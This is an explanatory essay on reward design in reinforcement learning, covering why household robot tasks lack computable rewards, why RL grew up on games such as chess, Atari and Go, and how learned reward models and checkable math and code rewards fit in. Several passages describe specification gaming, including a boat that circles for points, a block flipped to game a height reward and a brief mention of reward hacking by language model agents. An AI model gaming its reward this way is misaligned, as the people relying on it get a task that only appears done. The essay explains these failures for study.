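# Why rewards are hard to write for real-world robot tasks, and why reinforcement learning grew up on games

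## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and training changes the system to increase the total reward. Programs trained this way play Atari video games and the board game Go at a very high level. Household work has proved harder, partly because somebody has to write the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to clean a table or scramble an egg. It isn't clear how to write a suitable reward for either task, and the reward has to be computed from the robot's sensor data. An Atari game already keeps a score, but a kitchen has no built-in measure of how clean the table is or how well the egg has set.

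### How reinforcement learning works

The system under training is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. For a table-clearing robot, the environment includes the table, the cups and even the robot's own motors. At regular time steps, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of the arm's joints, and sends back an action, such as a set of motor commands. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. The agent also receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule that produces this number is the reward function, which a person usually writes before training starts.

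*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward function as it is usually written, as a function that takes the current state, the action and the next state and returns a number. The state is the full description of the situation, down to the position of every cup. A simulator stores that description, and a program can read it. Christiano and colleagues instead write the reward as a function of the observation and the action, which are all that is available to a physical robot.

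One attempt at a task, from start to finish, is an episode. Training does not aim at the largest reward at any single step. It aims at the return, which adds up the rewards of the whole episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … up to the last step

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1, all rewards count equally.

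Suppose the designer of the table robot subtracts 1 point for every step, to discourage delay, and adds 10 points at the step when the camera first shows a bare table. The robot lifts one of two cups, carries it to the sink, lifts the other and carries that to the sink, so the episode has four steps with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 9 (10 minus 1 for the step). With γ = 1, the return is 6. With γ = 0.9, it is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 6.56, or about 3.85. A clumsier robot that needs six steps gets a return of 4 with γ = 1 and about 1.22 with γ = 0.9, so training will favour the quicker one.

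The choice of discount factor matters more as tasks get longer. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only about 0.003% at γ = 0.9. Designers sometimes treat discounting as part of the task and sometimes only as a way to help the algorithm learn.

The return also depends on chance, since the cups may be in different places each time. The goal of training is therefore to raise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes. Many algorithms alternate between running the current policy to estimate its expected return and changing the policy to make actions that led to higher returns more likely.

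### What the person wants, the task metric and the reward function

Someone who asks for a clean table also wants the cups unbroken and any letters kept out of the bin. Most of this goes unsaid, and the person might not think of it until something went wrong. The task metric is the measure the designer uses to judge the finished policy, such as the share of trials that end with a bare table. The reward function is the rule that assigns numbers during training. The metric can differ from what the person wants, and the reward function can differ from the metric, though it is easy to speak of all three as one thing.

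Suppose the table robot reaches for the edge of the table and then sweeps both cups onto the floor. This takes two steps, with rewards of −1 and 9, so the return is 8, compared with 6 for the robot that used the sink. The sweep also counts as a success on the metric because the table is bare, but the person is dissatisfied. If the designer added "and no cup is broken" to the metric, the sweep would no longer count as a success, but the reward function would still give it the higher return and training would still produce it.

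In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small simulated worlds designed to make the gap visible. Each world has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which the agent never receives and which records what the designers wanted. In one world, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The reward function gives 50 points for reaching the goal, subtracts 1 for each step and does not depend on where the box ends up. The performance function subtracts a further 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent cannot get it out. The short path pushes the box into such a spot and a longer path avoids this, so the policy with the best return does not have the best performance. Leike and colleagues call this kind of task a specification problem. They add that outside such toy worlds the performance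 function exists only implicitly, in the designer's wishes, and the designer has no more access to it than the agent does. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) repeats the exercise with language models as the agents and calls the two totals observed reward and hidden reward.

The metric and the reward function can also diverge when both are fully written down. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues used a simulated agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The metric was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent was not hungry. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward function consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed with thirsty or not. The researchers asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to choose these numbers, along with a learning algorithm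 and its settings, to maximize the metric. Of the 30, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended.

The experts tended to make the mistake of grading each situation by how good it was, even though the algorithm added the grades up. Being hungry but not thirsty is a reasonable position, since the agent can now go and eat. But if a designer grades it as highly as having eaten, an agent gets the largest total by walking to the water and drinking for the rest of the episode.

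On some current robot tasks, the metric and the reward function coincide. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives 10 points in its cup-grasping task for lifting the cup to at least 0.20 metres, and uses the same condition to decide whether a trial counts as a success. The reward adds only light penalties for joint speed and rapid changes of action. The condition may not capture everything a person would want from a robot that picks up cups. It concerns only height, so a cup held upside down would meet it.

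### Sparse rewards, reward hacking and well-specified rewards

The cup reward is sparse, meaning that the agent rarely receives it, in this case only when the cup is high enough. Booth and colleagues point out that a reward function that exactly matches the task metric is often sparse, with 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because an untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random and may never lift the cup. Every episode then has the same return, so the returns provide no basis for choosing between actions. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards for partial progress, such as moving the gripper closer to the cup. *RARM* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring a robot's progress from images, describes the need to shape rewards separately for each task as a long-standing constraint on robot manipulation, because the tasks are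 long and success comes only at the end. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designer did not want. Sweeping the cups to the floor is an example. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office-cleaning robot rewarded when it detects no mess. The robot could earn that reward by switching off its vision or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. Knox and colleagues object to the word "hacking" because it suggests that the machine is misbehaving, when it has correctly maximised the function people gave it. DeepMind (2020) likewise blames the task specification rather than the learning algorithm.

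A well-specified reward meets two conditions. A program can compute it from the information it has, and the behaviour that maximises it is the behaviour the designer wants. The second condition is hard to check directly because nobody has the correct function to compare against. A partial check is possible because people can often rank two episodes even when they cannot score either one. If people agree that episode A is better than episode B, then A should have the higher return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this into a measurable property called reward alignment, the extent to which a reward function preserves people's preferences.

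Knox and colleagues applied the ranking check to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, assuming that anybody would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions with enough detail for the calculation, seven assigned a higher return to the drive that ended in a crash.

### The argument of 2017

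Christiano and colleagues worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, two AI companies, and their paper proposed a way round the whole business of writing rewards. The introduction gives the case in running prose. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large neural network, has succeeded on large problems where the reward was well specified.
2. For many real tasks, nobody knows how to write such a reward.
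3. A simple reward that approximates the goal will often produce behaviour that maximises the reward without satisfying the person.
4. People can recognise good behaviour in some tasks where they can neither define it nor demonstrate it.

Conclusion: the system should learn its reward function from people.

The first premise rests on Atari games and Go. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) later contrasted such games, which come with a score or a winner, with tasks like answering emails or running a business, which come with neither. The objective of these tasks is available only indirectly, through the intentions of the person who wants the work done.

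The second premise covers several different problems, since Christiano and colleagues speak of goals that are complex, poorly defined or hard to specify. A cook may know exactly what a good scrambled egg is and still have no way to compute it from a camera image. Or the measurements may be easy to make, but the cook may be unable to say which of them matter and how much. In addition, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* observes, the person who knows the task usually does not know reinforcement learning and so cannot easily write the reward function.

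The word "often" in the third premise is the paper's own, and it means that a crude reward may sometimes work perfectly well. In *Learning through human feedback*, the two companies' announcement of the research, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) gave a stronger warning that getting the goal even slightly wrong could lead to undesirable or dangerous behaviour.

The standard illustration of the fourth premise is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers spent about two hours writing a reward function for it. The function multiplies the speed of backward rotation by the sum of 1, 0.3 times the robot's height, 0.1 times a term for the motion of the joints, and 0.05 times the speed of backward sliding. The robot trained with this function did flip, but less elegantly than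 one trained on human judgements. The movement would also have been hard to demonstrate, because a person has no natural way to steer a body of that shape.

That last point matters to the argument because demonstrations are the obvious alternative to writing a reward. Where a person can perform the task, a system can copy the performance directly (imitation learning) or work backwards from it to a reward function (inverse reinforcement learning). Premise 4 covers the tasks where neither method works. Another alternative is for a person to watch the agent and give every reward themselves. Christiano and colleagues reject this because it would take too much human time, since training may take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They propose collecting far fewer human judgements and training a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then supply the rewards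 in the person's place.

Leike and colleagues (2018) state two assumptions of this approach. The first is that a network can learn what people want accurately enough. The second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This resembles premise 4 but compares amounts of effort. Leike and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the bare answer may be no easier than finding it.

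Robotics researchers still describe the problem in much the same way. *RoboReward* (2026), which tests general-purpose AI models as judges of robot behaviour, says that reliance on human supervision or hand-written rewards has greatly limited reinforcement learning for robots in general settings.

The history of games as a testing ground, which comes next, tests premise 1. Games whose score leads to the wrong behaviour test it again and supply the first cases for premise 3. Premise 2 depends on whether sensors can detect a clean table or a cooked egg, and whether a designer can list and weigh everything that matters in a household task. Attempts to reward partial progress also test premise 3. The experiments with human comparisons test premise 4. The ways engineers now train physical robots test the conclusion, because some of those robots learn without a reward function.

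## Why games became the standard test for reinforcement learning

### Chess and checkers

Researchers gave computers games to play well before reinforcement learning took its present form. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a general-purpose computer could play chess. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, admitted that the question was perhaps of no practical importance. He hoped that solving it would open the way to other problems, such as translating between languages and routing telephone calls. He had four reasons for starting with chess:

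1. The problem is sharply defined, both in the moves a player may make and in the goal, which is checkmate.
2. It is neither trivial nor too hard to solve satisfactorily.
3. People generally believe that skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them to accept mechanical thinking or to narrow their idea of what thinking is.
4. Chess consists of separate squares, pieces and turns, which suits a digital computer.

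Shannon wrote the goal of chess as a function that gives +1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. A program can easily recognise checkmate, but to tell whether an early position is won, it would have to follow every line of play to the end. Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ lines, so a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He therefore proposed an approximate score for mid-game positions, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of legal moves, whose sizes he called rough estimates. This score can mislead, since a player who is a queen ahead may still lose, but checkmate is still an exact goal.

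In the *IBM Journal* of July 1959, Arthur Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play checkers better than the person who programmed it. He preferred a game to a problem "taken from life" because a game removes many complications of detail. He listed five things that a task for studying learning should have:

1. No known procedure guarantees a win or a draw, so there is something to learn.
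2. There is a definite goal, and at least one intermediate measure that is known to help. In checkers, the measure is the number of pieces on each side.
3. The rules are definite and known. Samuel remarked that many problems of economic importance fail this condition.
4. People already know enough about the activity to test the machine's progress.
5. Many people are familiar with it and can understand what the program does.

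Even in checkers, Samuel had to specify part of the goal. His program scored an advantage in pieces as good. If the sign of that score were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would make it better at that. Samuel considered the sign one of the instructions that define the task, so the experimenter had to set it.

Samuel met another difficulty in endgames with two kings against one, which the stronger side nearly always wins. Every move led to a win eventually, so the program had no basis for choosing the move that won soonest. Samuel fixed this by reducing the score a little for each move between a position and the win. The designer of the table-clearing robot subtracts a point per step for the same reason.

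### The rewards in backgammon, Atari games and Go

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing both sides of the board. The network received no reward until the end of the game, when it received four numbers recording which side had won and whether the win was ordinary or a gammon, which counts double. Tesauro left out the triple-value win because it almost never happens. A later version lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

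This reward was sparse, but the network received it in every game, unlike the reward for lifting a cup. At the start of training, the moves were random and a game could last thousands of steps, but one side always took its last checker off the board eventually.

Atari games give rewards more often. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network called DQN on seven of them, using only the screen images, the reward, the list of possible actions and a signal that the game had ended. The reward was the change in the game's score. DQN beat a human expert on three of the seven.

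Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same settings for every game, but scores differ enormously in size. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Mnih and colleagues therefore replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1 during training, which is called reward clipping. They still tested the finished agents on the real scores.

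Clipping rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy hits thirty targets worth 10 points each, for a score of 300, and another hits a single target worth 1,000. If each reward is clipped to 1, their totals become 30 and 1, so training favours the policy with the lower score. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes the effect as optimising how often rewards arrive. Clipping does no harm in Pong, because no reward is larger than 1. In other games, the reward used for training already differed slightly from the score used to measure performance.

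AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had the simplest reward of the three. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a reward of 0 for every move before the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions. After reinforcement learning, it won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human moves. The complete program, which also searched ahead, beat the European champion by five games to none.

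Even this reward required a choice of rules. Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that different sets of Go rules can, in rare cases, give different results for the same game. The AlphaGo researchers used the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a program can compute the score of any game.

### How an Atari cartridge becomes a learning problem

DQN played its games through the Arcade Learning Environment, a piece of software that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built for comparing learning programs. The games come from the Atari 2600, a home console that went on sale in 1977. A cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes of code, and the console's working memory is 128 bytes. A program called Stella imitates the console on a modern computer, and the Arcade Learning Environment connects Stella to the agent. An episode runs like this:

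1. A reset command starts the game from the beginning.
2. The agent receives the current screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high.
3. The agent chooses one of 18 actions, made up of nine joystick positions with the button pressed or not.
4. Stella runs the game forward by one frame.
5. The software reads the score and subtracts the score of the previous frame. The difference is the reward.
6. The software checks whether the game is over. If it is, the episode ends. Otherwise the agent receives the new screen and the cycle continues.

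If the score goes from 0 to 0, then to 30, then to 50, the rewards are 0, 30 and 20. They add up to 50, the final score. This holds for a game of any length, because the intermediate scores cancel:

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_T − s_{T−1}) = s_T − s₀

Here s₀ is the score at the start and s_T is the score at the end. With a discount factor of 1 and no reward clipping, the agent with the highest expected return is therefore also the agent with the highest expected final score.

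A programmer still has to prepare each game once. Defazio and Graepel (2014), in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, explain that this means working out how to extract the score from the console's memory and how to detect that the game has ended. Version 0.4 of the software supported 61 games. A few also needed a time limit. In Tennis, for example, an agent could otherwise play forever by refusing to serve.

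Defazio and Graepel considered Atari games remarkably well suited to reinforcement learning because most are short and show a score that can serve as the reward "without issue". They added that games for newer consoles last longer and have moved away from scores.

The software can also save the complete state of a game and restore it later, so an agent can try one action, see what follows, then return to the saved moment and try another. Many physical tasks don't allow this, because their effects can't be reversed, as when a cook overcooks an egg.

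Games can also run much faster in an emulator, which can produce up to 6,000 frames a second, than on the console, which shows 60. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives 200 million frames as a common length for a training run. That would take about 39 days at the console's speed, but takes a little over nine hours at 6,000 frames a second.

The agent's own calculations slow training considerably. Defazio and Graepel's agents took about 130 actions a second, compared with the 12 they would have taken in real time. Training one agent on one game usually took between one and three days.

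### Four properties of a game's reward

The procedure works because the reward in a game has four properties. Rewards for clearing a table and scrambling an egg lack these properties to different degrees.

The rules of a game define what counts as success. Two people who watch the same game of Space Invaders cannot disagree about the score, and if two sets of Go rules conflict, researchers can pick one. No rulebook defines a clean table. One person would leave a vase and a folded newspaper on it, while another would expect a bare surface. Similarly, some people like their eggs soft and others want them firm. A robot's designer could pick one standard, but the person eating the egg may not share it.

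A program can also read the result of a game directly. The score of an Atari game is a number in the console's memory, and a computer that plays checkers already stores the position of every piece. DQN received only the screen image, but the software that calculated its rewards could read the memory, so the reward was correct even when the image was hard to interpret. A program that rewards a kitchen robot has no such separate source and usually relies on the same sensors the robot uses to act. A camera may show crumbs on a table fairly well, but not whether the middle of an egg has set.

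Nothing outside the game matters to the result. A chess player who sacrifices a queen and then gives checkmate has lost nothing, because the queen has no value once the game is over. When a robot clears a table, the cups and letters it moves still have value afterward. A robot that cooks a perfect egg may also have scratched the pan or left the stove on, and someone who checked only the egg would not notice either problem.

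Finally, a game's reward takes almost no time to compute. In a run of 200 million frames, with one action for every four frames, the agent acts 50 million times. A person who spent one second judging each action would need about 19 months without a break, while the emulator only has to subtract one score from another. A person can check a table at a glance, but not millions of times. Judging an egg properly may mean cutting it open or eating it, so each test also uses up an egg.

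A task can have one of these properties without the other. If a household agreed that a clean table meant an empty one, the rules would be settled, but a program would still have to recognise an empty table from camera images. A simulator that stored the position of every crumb would let a program read the state of the table exactly, but people could still disagree about whether a clean table could have a newspaper on it.

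### Whether the reward explains the choice of games

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons for using Atari games to test reinforcement learning. The games vary enough to require general ability, they are interesting and challenging for people, and an independent party made them, so the experimenter could not design the test to suit the method. These criteria, which do not include a ready-made reward, are the same three that Bellemare and colleagues used when they introduced the software.

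The need for a usable score may have been too obvious to mention. Adding a game to the software requires specifying its reward and how it ends, so somebody would have to write a reward for any game without a usable score. Whatever attracted researchers to Atari, every game they found there already had a reward.

Games are also easier than housework for reasons unrelated to rewards. Emulated games run fast, restart instantly and never break anything. An equally fast and safe simulated kitchen would remove much of the difficulty of training a robot to clear a table. The simulator would store where each cup was and whether it had broken, and training could run for millions of episodes without anybody putting the cups back. Someone would still have to choose the reward, which means deciding what belongs on the table and how to weigh a broken cup against a slow job. Cooking an egg would be harder,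 because the simulator would first have to model how an egg cooks.

Human scores are another attraction. They give researchers a yardstick, and they prove that a person can learn the game. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, use the standard conversion:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On this scale, random play scores 0 and the human player scores 100. In the game H.E.R.O., Bellemare and colleagues recorded 712 points for random play, 6,087 for a beginner and 6,459 for their best learning agent, so the agent scores about 107. Comparing a person with a machine this way depends partly on the reward, because the same number has to measure both. For a robot task involving a table, researchers could compare success rates or times, but they would first have to agree on what counts as success.

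Castro prefers test environments that people developed for purposes other than reinforcement learning, because this helps avoid faulty reward functions. The designers of Atari games wrote their scoring systems to entertain human players, years before anyone trained an agent on them. Such scores can still reward the wrong behavior. Machado and colleagues mention agents that collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human player would see as the main goal.

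Researchers also use games out of custom and convenience. Castro suggests that Atari remains among the most used benchmarks partly because reviewers understand it, and notes that researchers are more likely to know video games than, for example, how to control balloons in the stratosphere. Samuel had made a similar point about checkers. Having many published results on the same games also gives newcomers a reason to use them.

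Comparing reinforcement learning methods is much easier when everyone has access to the same environment, and such comparisons are common. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking, reports that of 144 reinforcement learning papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference that were not mainly theoretical, 131 compared at least two methods on one or more environments. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits the availability of environments with greatly stimulating research.

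Counts of the environments in published papers show how widely games spread, and also where they did not. Aitchison and colleagues compared citations in March 2022 for five benchmarks in which the agent sees images and chooses from a fixed list of actions:

| Benchmark | Citations |
|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | 2,295 |
| VizDoom | 610 |
| DeepMind Lab | 380 |
| Procgen | 166 |
| Gym Retro | 119 |

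The Arcade Learning Environment has almost twice as many citations as the other four together, though it is also older. A paper may cite one of the five without running its games, and the list does not include robot simulators.

Researchers in some branches of reinforcement learning rarely used Atari games. *Escape Room* (2018) examined 42 papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a long task into smaller ones, from AAAI conferences since 2010. Only three used the Arcade Learning Environment. Another 44 environments appeared in one paper each, and most of the environments had no public code. Researchers in this area mainly built small tests for their own methods and wrote the rewards themselves.

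Some games have no ready-made reward good enough for training. Minecraft, in which players can build whatever they like, has no overall score, so the experimenter has to choose a task and write a reward for it. Researchers adopted it anyway, and *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists it among the new test environments that followed the success of Atari.

Researchers valued games for more than a convenient score, since for some games they still had to design rewards. The strategy game Dota 2 has a winner, but Mathewson recounts that OpenAI's researchers trained their agent on a weighted combination of many game signals, which Dota experts had designed. When they rewarded only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower. For the racing game Gran Turismo, Sony's researchers rewarded progress around the track, found that the agent could earn a lot of reward by following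 a fast opponent, and then added a reward for overtaking.

### What simulated robots add

Simulated robots were also a standard test, alongside video games. According to *S-RL Toolbox* (2018), researchers often used Atari games for actions that come from a fixed list and favoured MuJoCo, a physics simulator, for continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint. MuJoCo's standard tasks include making a simulated body hop, walk or run.

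These bodies come with no score, so a researcher writes the reward, typically forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. People also wrote the reward for Cart Pole, a much older task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. According to Mathewson, the people who programmed the task decided that the longer the pole stayed up, the better.

Tasks other than games can also have well-specified rewards. For running forward in a simulator, a program can calculate the speed at each step, and researchers who want only a test of control may not care if the gait is ugly. A good simulator would also make a reward for clearing a table easy to compute, but the designer would still have to decide what to reward. Researchers seem to have chosen tasks partly to suit the rewards they could write.

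Another possible explanation is that simulated robots are fast, safe and easy to restart. Imitation learning helps to separate the explanations, because copying a demonstration requires no reward during training. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) found 66 environments in the papers it covered, and six of them accounted for more than 80% of all uses. The six were Cart Pole, Mountain Car, a simulated robot arm and three simulated bodies that walk, hop or run. None was a video game. Researchers who could have trained without a reward still chose much the same simulated tasks, presumably for speed, convenience and comparability, though a reward may also have helped them grade the results.

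The evidence suggests that every standard environment had a computable reward, and that other advantages helped decide which environments became popular. Scores alone therefore do not explain why reinforcement learning grew up on games. Reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise by definition, but researchers could have chosen tasks where that number was hard to produce. Mathewson thinks they mostly stayed with tasks where it was easy. In his view, people could program the rewards because they had also programmed the environments, whereas nobody programs the real world.

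A good reward did not guarantee success either. Mnih and colleagues recall that attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, although a win in those games is at least as clear as in backgammon. One explanation at the time was that the dice in backgammon helped the program explore a wide range of positions. Reinforcement learning needed better networks, more computing power and, in AlphaGo's case, millions of human moves to produce a Go program that could beat a professional.

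Christiano and colleagues were right in the first premise of their 2017 argument, that deep reinforcement learning had succeeded where the reward was well specified. But researchers had made relatively few attempts elsewhere, and the tasks without good rewards were often also slow and physical, so we cannot tell from the successes alone which of these obstacles mattered most.

### Mathematics and code with checkable answers

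Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics problems and programming tasks. The model writes a solution, and a program checks it by comparing the final answer with a stored correct one or, for programming tasks, by running the code on prepared tests. The reward is often 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, much like a win or a loss in Go.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards of this kind for R1-Zero, a model it released in January 2025. It decided against a trained reward model, partly because the language model might learn to exploit the reward model's errors during large-scale training.

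These tasks share the four properties of a game's reward. The answer key or tests define success, a program can apply them, the outcome affects nothing else, and each check takes few resources. But the tasks also share most of the other advantages of games. A model can make many attempts at once, restart from the same question and break nothing. People wrote many of the problems for students or programmers, so a model's results can be compared with human results.

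Writing an essay has nearly all of those other advantages too. A model can produce essays quickly, start again easily and do no damage, and people have long set and marked essay questions. But a program can't check an essay against an answer key, so developers who want to improve essays by reinforcement learning need a substitute, such as a model of human judgements. Since essay writing is about as fast and safe as mathematics and code, this difference supports the view that developers chose those two subjects partly because their results can be checked. It doesn't rule out other motives, since developers also wanted models that could program and solve mathematical problems.

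Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar division among rewards in a broader survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents*. They started from 2,183 papers and selected more than 200 environments for closer study. They report that the field has split into environments built around language models and environments for specific domains. Over time, rewards have moved away from frequent hand-written signals towards sparse rewards, such as a check of the answer at the end of a long solution, and rewards based on human preferences, such as a judgement of an essay.

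Castro argues that video games are still relevant to research despite the rise of language models. He says the success of language models rests on decades of work done without them in mind, and that careful experiments on games can still produce results that apply to language models.

Even in mathematics, a correct final answer may not be all the person wanted. A student who asks for help with an equation needs steps that make sense, but a reward based only on the final answer is the same for a sound solution as for one with two errors that cancel out. Code can likewise pass every test and still fail on an input nobody thought to test.

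## When a game's score is not what the designer wants

### Two uses of a score

A game's score can be used to compare learning algorithms, or it can stand for a task someone wants done. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) separate these two uses in *Specification gaming*. Researchers who compare algorithms on Atari games want to know which one can get the most points, so it doesn't matter if an agent gets them through a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues even consider this a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach its objective. But if someone wants the task itself done, the same loophole is a failure.

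In one example, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. An algorithm that discovers this has learned well how to earn the reward, but it hasn't done the task the designer wanted.

AlphaGo also surprised experts with a move that proved pivotal against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place this move and the flipped block on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say there is no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones. Go leaves little room for disagreement, since the players want to win and the reward is for winning, but other games leave more.

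### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

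The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timed so that it reached them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher, on average, than human players.

Suppose a boat that finishes the race hits 30 targets on the way, while a circling boat hits three targets every ten seconds. The circling boat matches that total after 100 seconds and keeps adding to it for as long as the game continues. A better learning algorithm would not fix this, and might only make the boat circle more efficiently.

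Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. But the game's designers chose to score targets, and they were designing for people. OpenAI expects that the vast majority of human players would try to complete the course. People know that the aim of a race is to finish, so the designers didn't need to convey that through the score.

The boat also complicates the distinction between the two uses of a score. OpenAI used CoastRunners as a yardstick, but it wanted to measure racing. The agent's high score was good evidence that it could collect points, but not that it could race. Machado and colleagues, with their looping Atari agents in mind, likewise warn that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean progress in AI. They used the score anyway because it was the most common measure.

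It is hard to say how often scores fail like this. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020 and call such behaviour common, but a list of failures leaves out the cases where a simple reward worked. OpenAI says that imperfect measures often work well. One remedy it suggests is to train an agent on many similar games so that the agent could infer a common-sense goal, such as finishing the race. But it warns that an agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road carries only a small penalty, then apply that lesson where leaving the road is dangerous.

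### When doing nothing gets the best score

Bellemare and colleagues found a different problem when they tested learning agents on 55 Atari games. The agents beat simple baselines, such as random play, in 40 of them, but in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best policy was to do nothing. They explain that an agent in Tennis needs fairly elaborate behaviour to win a point but only very simple behaviour to avoid losing one. Episodes stopped after five minutes, so an agent that never served could finish with zero, which was better than losing.

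The boat's circling was the best possible policy for its game's score, but doing nothing in tennis was not, because a good player wins and scores above zero. Doing nothing outscored the learning agents of the time only because they played badly. A tennis coach would probably prefer a beginner who plays and loses to one who refuses to serve, but the score ranks the one who refuses higher. This matters for an agent that learns by trial and error, because it starts as a beginner.

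Researchers also have to decide how to treat the loss of a life, which may not change the score. Some end the training episode there, which can teach the agent to avoid dying. Machado and colleagues recommend against this, partly because it uses knowledge of the particular game and partly because earlier work had found that it could make agents worse. *TopoExplore* (2026), which proposes a way of exploring difficult games, ends an attempt when the agent loses a life in Montezuma's Revenge but not in Pitfall!, where dying is a useful way to get back to the left edge of the screen.

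### Montezuma's Revenge

An agent can learn nothing from a score even when the score is correct. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of rooms full of traps, collecting keys to open doors. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the first level has 24 rooms, and a player must visit at least 15 of them to finish it. The player also needs three of the four keys and has to save two of them until the third-to-last room. The player earns points for collecting gems, defeating enemies and using keys, but not for walking towards a gem, an enemy or a door.

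Suppose the first points required one exact sequence of ten actions, each chosen from the 18 that the joystick allows. A random player would produce that sequence about once in 3.6 trillion attempts (18¹⁰). A standard training run of 50 million actions allows five million attempts, so the run would have about a one in 700,000 chance of success. Scoring is easier in the real game because many different sequences reach the same place, but an untrained agent can still play for a very long time without scoring, and it learns as little from that as the robot that never lifts the cup.

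In 2013, Bellemare and colleagues thought the game needed planning far beyond what the methods they had tested could do. Researchers have since made a lot of progress, mostly by giving agents some other reason to explore. *Learning to Play* describes an agent from 2020 that succeeded across 57 Atari games, with a separate controller managing its learning in each one. Scientific American reported that researchers at Uber AI had beaten some of the hardest Atari games with Go-Explore, a family of algorithms that return to a promising place and then explore from there.

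Some of these methods rely on knowledge that the researchers supply. For Montezuma's Revenge, *TopoExplore* and the version of Go-Explore it uses for comparison divide the game into cells by level, room, keys held and player position, all read from the console's memory. Cells one level behind the furthest level reached get a tenth of the weight, and there is an extra weight connected with having more keys. The researchers leave the score unchanged but build their knowledge of what matters in the game into the search.

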